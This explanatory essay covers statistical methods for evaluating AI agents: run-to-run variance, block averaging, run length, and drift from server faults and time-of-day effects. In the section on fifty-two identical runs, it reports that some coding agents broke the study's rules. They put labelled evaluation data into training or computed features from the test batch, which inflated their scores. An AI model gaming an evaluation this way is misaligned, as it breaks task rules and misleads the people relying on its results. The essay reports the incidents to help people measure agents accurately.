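An agent's early choices usually remain in its context and influence everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different strategies. An agent that decides at step 5 to rewrite a module from scratch will probably still be working on it at step 200.

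Removing part of the history can weaken this effect. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, and limited one model's context to its most recent turns. The shorter this window, the longer the model stayed accurate, because its context contained fewer of its old mistakes. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. A short window suits only tasks in which the latest turns contain all the necessary information, which is not true of most agent tasks.

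A run can also fail in a way that it never recovers from. *LEAD* (2026) calls this the "no-recovery bottleneck" and proposes splitting the task into parts, checking a few steps ahead and combining overlapping predictions as a remedy. The risk of such a failure therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

In the long business simulation *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Some runs did very well, but every model also had runs that went badly. In the bad runs, the agent typically misread its situation, for instance by believing an order had already arrived, and then pursued irrelevant problems or gave up. These breakdowns generally came well after the model's memory was full, so filling the memory did not explain them. The best model at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the failure rates are out of date.

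According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a run of Vending-Bench takes roughly two thousand messages, and language models write the suppliers' replies, which adds randomness. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. A run of two thousand messages therefore produces only one business history and one final balance. Blocks of daily profit can show how steady that business was, but not how often the same agent would go bankrupt in other runs.

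Many other runs are too short to have a long-term average. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and sending an email about it. The best model's correct runs averaged 8.7 steps. The first steps mostly look for files and the last ones change them, so the steps are not repeated measurements of the same thing.

### An agent with two kinds of run

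Suppose an agent chooses a plan at the start of each run and keeps it until the run ends. In half of the runs it follows a good plan and succeeds on 90% of steps, and in the other half it follows a bad plan and succeeds on 10%. Within a run, steps succeed or fail independently.

An evaluator records one run of 1,000 steps. Under either plan, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. Block averaging gives the same standard error at every block length, apart from noise, because the steps within the run are independent. The evaluator reports a success rate of about 90% or about 10%, depending on the plan, plus or minus 2 points.

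The average success rate across runs is 50%, and the run averages have a standard deviation of 40 points. This is a permanent version of the false plateau described earlier, because the agent never switches plans during a run. Even an endless run would not reveal the other plan.

The correlation between any two steps of the same run is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, where 0.16 is the variance between runs and 0.25 the total variance. One run of any length is therefore worth at most 1/0.64, or 1.6, independent steps. Dividing the same 1,000 steps among more runs helps greatly:

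| Number of runs | Steps per run | Standard error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 |

The evaluator should also show the individual run averages, since no run of this agent succeeds on anything like 50% of its steps.

Disagreement between physics simulations usually means that they were too short, because the long-term average should not depend on the starting shape. When an agent's runs disagree, however, the difference may be a real property of the agent. A user who starts one run gets either the good plan or the bad one, and the average over many runs should include both in proportion to how often each occurs.

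### Fifty-two identical runs of each agent

A large experiment from September 2026 found the same kind of gap between precision within a run and variation across runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. Each agent could run 40 experiments. The researchers then scored each delivered program on one million unseen flights. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

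One study combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Excluding runs that broke the rules on using data, the typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107. The best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average.

Each delivered program's score was much more precise than this, with a standard error of about 0.0005 if flights are treated as independent. The runs therefore varied more than twenty times as much as scoring error could explain. Scoring one program on more flights would have improved the estimate for that program but added almost no information about the agent.

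If an evaluator compares two pairings that use the same model and runs each three times, the weaker one comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. To estimate how many runs would be enough, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

runs of each = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference in means)²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The widest gap between any two of the six pairings needs about 20 runs of each. Telling two agents apart on the same model takes between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These numbers are probably too low for planning a new study, because the researchers chose the widest gaps after seeing the results. A complete ranking would need more runs still, since some pairings were closer together.

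Someone who only wants a good program needs fewer runs. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

Some of the variation came from runs that broke the rules. Five of the 312 runs added the labelled evaluation data to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. Five more runs broke a different rule by computing features from the batch of flights they had to score. At a rate of ten in 312, a set of three runs has a 91% chance of including no violation, so an evaluation with only a few runs would probably miss this behaviour.

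### Success and the length of a run

Longer runs often have lower success rates, but that does not prove that length causes failure. Harder tasks take more steps, and an agent that is stuck keeps going after a successful one would have stopped. If easy tasks take 5 steps and succeed 80% of the time, and hard ones take 20 steps and succeed 30% of the time, long runs will succeed less often even if no step makes a later one harder.

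Ranaldi and colleagues grouped WorldBench runs by the number of steps the agent took and found that success generally fell with length. They also grouped tasks by the number of steps in a reference solution, which does not depend on what the agent did. With this second grouping, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success fell from 60.6% on two-step tasks to 35.1% on five-step tasks. Grouping by reference steps removes the effect of struggling agents taking longer, but five-step tasks may also be harder in other ways. Each model attempted each task only once, so the data cannot show whether longer runs of the same task do worse.

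The exact percentages also need caution because they look like points on a fitted line rather than raw success rates. Each model's success rate falls by the same amount with each additional step, to within a tenth of a point (8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.0 for GPT-5), but with about 264 five-step tasks, chance should move each rate by around three points.

A test with different step limits gives better evidence that runs get trapped. Increasing the limit from 30 to 50 steps raised the success rate of the six models tested by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, although 10% to 58% of runs had reached the limit of 30. The gain equals 2% to 6% of those runs. Ranaldi and colleagues report that agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making unproductive edits.

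#### Accuracy per step

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent cannot repair a mistake, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. To complete 196 steps half the time, it would need a 99.65% chance of success at each step.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested a model on a job of this length, in which it computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, through 196 tool calls that depended on one another. The paper presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Its method made the arithmetic reliable by repeating each basic calculation and taking the most common answer, which raises p. Keeping track of progress is a separate difficulty, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that the model in the MD5 test lost track of the round number, which it did not write down.

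The grading rule can determine whether a mistake affects one score or all later ones. Suppose a model keeps a running total for 1,000 steps and adds correctly 99.5% of the time. If the grader checks only whether each addition is right, given the previous total, the average score is 99.5% and runs differ by a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If the grader checks whether the total itself is right, every score after the first mistake is zero, assuming later mistakes do not cancel it. The average score is then about 20%, and runs differ by a standard deviation of 19 points. Blocks within one run give a useful error bar only under the first rule.

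### What blocks within one run can still answer

Block averaging gives a valid error bar for one run's average over a period of steady behaviour. This is the right error bar for a company that wants to know how well the agent it deployed in March has been handling requests, because the company has only that one run. It does not cover how the average might change if the company restarted the agent.

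Block averages can also show that an agent's success rate changed during a run. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its first 500 steps, then gets stuck and succeeds on 10% of the next 500. The estimated standard error is about 13 percentage points with ten blocks, 23 with four, and 40 with two. The estimate keeps rising as the blocks get longer because their averages still differ, and a plot of those averages shows where the failure began.

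Discarding the starting period would be a mistake here. An automatic rule might keep only the second half, where the scores are steady, and give a success rate of 10%. Researchers running simulations discard the start because it is artificial, but an agent's first steps are part of the task. Discarding the first steps makes sense only if the evaluator fixed the cut-off beforehand and wants to know about later behaviour, such as how a simulated shop performs once its shelves are stocked.

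#### How long the runs should be

For a fixed number of steps, several shorter runs usually give more information about an agent than one long run, as the example with two plans shows. But runs can also be too short. Suppose every run starts with a 90% success rate, and at each step has a 0.2% risk of entering a state it never leaves, where the success rate is 10%. Over 50 steps, only about 10% of runs get trapped and the average success rate is 86%. Over 1,000 steps, 86% of runs get trapped and the average is 45%. If users run the agent for 1,000 steps, adding more 50-step runs to the evaluation would only give a more precise estimate of the 86% average, not of the 45% that users would see.

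Grossfield and colleagues similarly warn simulators that short runs may miss a slow change of shape, however many are done. Each run should therefore be long enough to match the intended use, and the remaining budget should go towards more runs. In this example, 20 runs of 1,000 steps give a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 27 points for one run.

Finding rare failures can take more runs than estimating the average. If one run in ten gets trapped, it takes 29 runs to have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one trapped run.

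## Scores that change with the date and hour

An evaluator can collect many long, independent runs and still get a misleading score if all the runs come from the same week. Most evaluators reach a model through a company's servers. Those servers, their software and the websites an agent visits can all change while the model stays the same. If the average score changes with them, the series is not stationary. Block averaging may then give an error bar that keeps growing with block length, or one that leaves out this variation completely.

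### Why a fixed model can score differently

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A separate fault from 25 August sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third fault could exclude the most probable next word from selection.

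Anthropic does not say how much accuracy fell. If misrouting made a request 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average score would have dropped by 0.16 points at first and 3.2 points in the worst hour. A single pass over 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the larger drop would be hard to notice. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

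The faults also depended on where a request went. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so two evaluators testing the same model on the same day could have been working under different conditions. Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so bad turns would have clustered within conversations.

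Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Load can still change a model's answers unintentionally. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different next word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, an open model, produced 80 different answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

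This experiment shows that load changes individual answers, but not that it changes the average score. There is no obvious reason why rounding would make answers wrong more often than it makes them right, so for most evaluations the effect is probably another source of random variation between runs.

Load can lower an agent's average score more directly, because slower replies let it complete fewer steps within a time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seemed to fluctuate with the time of day, probably for this reason, but Anthropic had not measured the effect. The company did find that the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with unlimited memory and processing power than under strict limits. Part of the gain came from crashes falling from 5.8% of tasks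 to 0.5%, and part from approaches that need plenty of memory.

The tasks can change as well. A shop may redesign the website where an agent has to place an order, or a software package may go offline. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have passed.

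### A pass rate that drops halfway

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 queries, and a server fault halfway through lowers the pass rate from 70% to 60%. The queries are otherwise independent. The average is 65%, and the naive standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/1,000), or 1.5 points.

Each half's pass rate differs from the overall average by 5 points. With k blocks, where k is even, the expected squared standard error is

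SE² = 0.225/1,000 + 0.05²/(k−1)

where 0.225 is the average variance of a single score within the two halves. Ten blocks give a standard error of about 2.2 points, four give 3.3 and two give 5.2. As with the agent that got stuck halfway through its run, the estimate never reaches a plateau, because there is no single mean to estimate. More data would not help either. With a million queries and the same drop halfway, ten blocks would still give 1.7 points.

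The naive error bar of 1.5 points is correct only for the average pass rate over exactly this period. For that average, the timing of the fault is fixed, and the only uncertainty comes from chance in the individual queries. None of these error bars covers next month's pass rate, because one drop doesn't show how often such faults occur or how long they last.

The two halves are more informative reported separately, as 70% and 60%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The 10-point difference has a standard error of 3.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the evaluator decided in advance to compare the halves. An evaluator who searches the data for the most striking split needs a stricter test, because a long series always contains some stretch that looks unusual.

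A cumulative-sum test accounts for this search. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences in time order, and finds the point where the running total is furthest from zero. The evaluator then divides its size by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are independent and nothing has changed, the result exceeds 1.36 only about 5% of the time. In this example, the running total should reach about 500 × 0.05, or 25, at the midpoint. Dividing by 0.477 × √1,000 gives 1.66, which would count as a change.

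The test can't tell whether a server fault caused the drop or the benchmark file simply listed easy tasks before hard ones.

### A rhythm that the blocks average away

A daily rhythm can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the pass rate rises and falls smoothly between 60% and 80% every day, and the evaluator makes ten queries every three hours for twelve weeks. Without blocks, the estimated standard error is 0.56 percentage points. It rises to 0.62 if each block holds the ten queries from one time of day, and to 0.75 if each block covers the better or worse half of a day. With one-day blocks, it falls to 0.55, because each block contains a full cycle and the rhythm has no effect on the differences between blocks.

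The lowest figure is correct for the average over all hours, because the evaluator sampled every part of the day equally. It does not apply to a score from a single hour. If an evaluator makes 1,000 queries in one sitting at a random hour, the naive standard error is about 1.4 points, but the daily rhythm adds an error with a standard deviation of 10/√2, or 7.1 points.

Running the benchmark every night at 2 a.m. is worse, because it looks like a careful long-term study. The daily rhythm shifts every night's score by the same amount, up to 10 points in this example, so the nightly scores would show no unusual variation at any block length, even after a year.

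### GPT-4o every three hours for three months

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such rhythms in a real model. They gave one multiple-choice physics task about batteries and light bulbs to a fixed version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent the task ten times every three hours, which produced 6,930 answers. Each correct decision about one of the four options earned a quarter of the full score. The mean score was 0.632, and single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. Scores showed no overall upward or downward trend.

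They averaged the ten answers at each time and used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies and measures how much each wave contributes to the variation, called its power. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They conclude that daily and weekly rhythms explain about 20% of the variance in average performance, with 14 points between the highest and lowest values.

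The published numbers do not support this conclusion. If the ten answers at each time are independent and nothing changes, the variance of their averages should be 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The six listed powers add up to 0.00139. Dividing that by the published share of 20.3% gives the variance of the series, about 0.0069. Random differences between answers could therefore explain almost all of the variation. If rhythms made up 20% of the variance and single answers had the same spread, the series should have had a variance of about 0.0082. With some 700 time points, the observed value is about three standard errors below that.

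The listed amplitudes of the waves do not match the 20% either. A wave of amplitude A has variance A²/2. The six amplitudes are between 0.0144 and 0.0165, so their combined variance is 0.0007, or 10% of the total. The mismatch arises because Tschisgale and Wulff take the square root of each wave's power as its amplitude but then count the whole power as variance. In the usual scaling of the software they used, a wave's power is A²/2, so the listed amplitudes are probably too small and the waves' true share of the variance is closer to 20%.

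But pure noise would also give about 20% under their procedure. They cut the series into overlapping segments of 175 time points, about 22 days each, calculated the power at each frequency and averaged it over the segments. With these settings, independent random values have an average power at each frequency of about 1.7% of the series variance. A frequency passed the test if its power exceeded 95% of the values from randomly shuffled versions of the series, which works out to a threshold of about 3.0%. The powers of any six frequencies that pass must therefore add up to at least 18%, and six that pass by chance would typically add up to about 21%. The six published powers are all between 3.0% and 4.0%.

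Chance could easily have produced six passing frequencies. The analysis tests 87 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about four should pass in pure noise. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass 27% of the time. Neighbouring frequencies, such as those of the 7.3-day and 5.5-day peaks, are not independent, which makes clusters of false peaks more likely. Choosing the largest peaks and adding their sizes also exaggerates the 14-point swing.

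The six periods are weak evidence for a daily rhythm that varies over the week. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the lack of a 24-hour peak to the weekly cycle, which can replace one daily peak with two others at 21.0 and 28.0 hours, and they match the second of these to their peak at 30.9 hours. They explain the peak at 9.6 hours as a side effect of a 12-hour wave, for which they give expected periods of 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but their formula gives 11.2 and 12.9 hours. The general formula also allows a peak at every whole number of cycles per week. Every frequency is at least as close to one of these as the 30.9-hour peak is to its prediction, so almost any set of peaks would appear to fit.

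Given the sampling error in the variance, the true average could still have varied between time points with a standard deviation of up to about 3 points. A better test would fit waves with periods of 24 hours and seven days, chosen in advance, to the whole series at once. At each period, noise would then produce an amplitude above 1.1 points only 5% of the time. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data and code, so anyone can run this test, though the result would apply only to one physics task and one old model.

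Their advice is sound even if there are no rhythms. They recommend spreading queries evenly over at least a full week and comparing hosted models with models on a local computer, where other users cannot affect the load.

#### Five days of agent runs

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, found no clear change over a shorter period. They had agents based on GPT-4.1 search simulated particle-collision data for signs of a new particle, and repeated the experiment over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but the agents' average results stayed roughly level.

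This makes a large effect of load less likely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Each configuration had only 16 runs. If 80% of runs succeed, the success rate for one day has a standard error of 10 points, and the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points between two days. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which Diefenbacher and colleagues consider normal. They also left failed runs out of the averages, so a fault that caused more failures might not have shown up in the averages.

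### Block bootstrap for separate requests

Some evaluators use time-series methods even when they have no evidence of changing conditions. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) proposes a protocol for asking a model the same question many times to see which brands it recommends. The protocol uses the moving-block bootstrap, which resamples short stretches of consecutive answers. Żatuchin argues that the answers are dependent, because the words within an answer depend on one another and all the answers share a prompt and a model, and that ordinary resampling would ignore this dependence.

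Each request starts a new conversation, so the model cannot see its earlier answers, and the shared prompt affects all answers equally. Neither therefore makes consecutive answers more alike than distant ones. Unless the provider returns stored answers, serial correlation can come only from changes in conditions during the evaluation, such as a server fault.

The bootstrap in the protocol could hardly detect such a change. It uses blocks of two answers from series of ten, so it misses anything that develops over more than two requests. For ten independent answers, it also underestimates the standard error by about 11% on average, compared with 5% for ordinary resampling. The paper shows the standard error falling as the number of answers grows, but Żatuchin acknowledges that this curve has the same shape for any data and so contains no information about autocorrelation.

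The protocol's first version also recommended fixed numbers of runs, based on a reliability of 0.58 with five runs and 0.81 with fifteen. The current version withdraws these numbers because the analysis program had replaced the real data with synthetic data. The first version's test for drift had also counted the word "Research" instead of brands. In the corrected analysis, five runs give a reliability of 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart, but only 0.27 for telling apart five versions of one question about gifts. Żatuchin now advises a pilot study instead of a fixed number of runs.

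Żatuchin collected all five of the original datasets and is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the protocol. The correction also describes a check on data from three other research teams. That check supported the general method for predicting reliability, but not the fixed numbers of runs.

### Designs that keep time out of the comparison

Protection against changing conditions has to come mostly from how the evaluator schedules queries, because no formula can recover information about hours or weeks the evaluation didn't cover.

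The easiest precaution is to shuffle the tasks before each benchmark pass, so that a fault in the second half affects easy and hard tasks alike. The fault still lowers the average score, but it doesn't make the hard tasks look harder than they are, and a drop halfway through can no longer come from the order of the file. The evaluator should also record when each query ran, because the drift tests need the scores in time order.

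When comparing models, the evaluator should alternate between them. Suppose two equally good models split the 1,000 queries in the example where the score drops from 70% to 60%. If one runs after the other, the second appears 10 points worse. If both attempt each task within a few minutes of each other, the fault lowers both scores equally and the expected difference is zero. It also helps to vary which model goes first.

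Running the models on different days adds an error that more queries cannot reduce. If each day's conditions shift the average score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models tested on separate days has an added error with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Zhou and colleagues ran their 16 models on different days between 23 March and 6 April 2026, so their data cannot separate differences between models from changes between dates. They acknowledge that changes in the providers' systems would break their assumption that runs are independent.

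Alternating removes only the changes that affect both models. Two companies' models run on different servers, so a fault at one company lowers only its own model's score. The comparison is then fair for that day but may not hold a week later.

Spreading the queries over several weeks reduces this problem. Querying at eight times a day, seven days a week, gives 56 slots, so 1,000 queries would put about 18 in each. If every slot gets the same number of queries, daily and weekly rhythms cancel out in the average. Repeating the schedule in other weeks also makes one fault less likely to dominate the score. If the evaluator treats weeks as blocks, four weeks give only three degrees of freedom, so the error bar will be wide.

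#### Testing for drift

A drift test compares scores from different periods. The simplest version splits the evaluation into an early and a late half, with the same tasks in both. The evaluator then repeatedly shuffles the early and late labels among the runs of each task and counts how often the shuffled halves' scores differ by at least as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, conditions probably changed.

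Using the same tasks in both halves makes the test more sensitive. With 500 different tasks in each half and a pass rate near 65%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the test reliably detects a change of about 8 points. If both halves use the same 500 tasks and the variance within tasks is 0.061, as in the 99-task example, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the detectable change falls to about 4 points.

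Without such a test, a difference of a few points between two dates is weak evidence of drift, because Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps that large between repeated passes by the same agent. An evaluator who tests for drift every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about once every 20 days.

A short evaluation can rule out drift only during the time it covers. Żatuchin found no clear drift in 150 answers, but they all came from a single run of 36 minutes. In a longer series from another team, ChatGPT answered a political questionnaire 100 times in each of several roles, and the distribution of answers changed between the first and second halves for 16% of the combinations of question and role. The same test found no change in any of 180 combinations with politically neutral questions, which suggests that the other changes were not simply false alarms. A second drift test, based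 on regression, flagged 142 of those 180, and Żatuchin now recommends replacing it with a shuffling test.

#### Reporting dates

An evaluator should report the dates and hours of the queries, the exact model version, the platform, and the number of requests that failed or timed out. With the dates, readers can check a score against faults that the provider discloses later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes of problems with output quality. The first fault had begun on 5 August. Anyone who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 between those dates could have learned only afterwards that some of their requests might have gone to the wrong servers.
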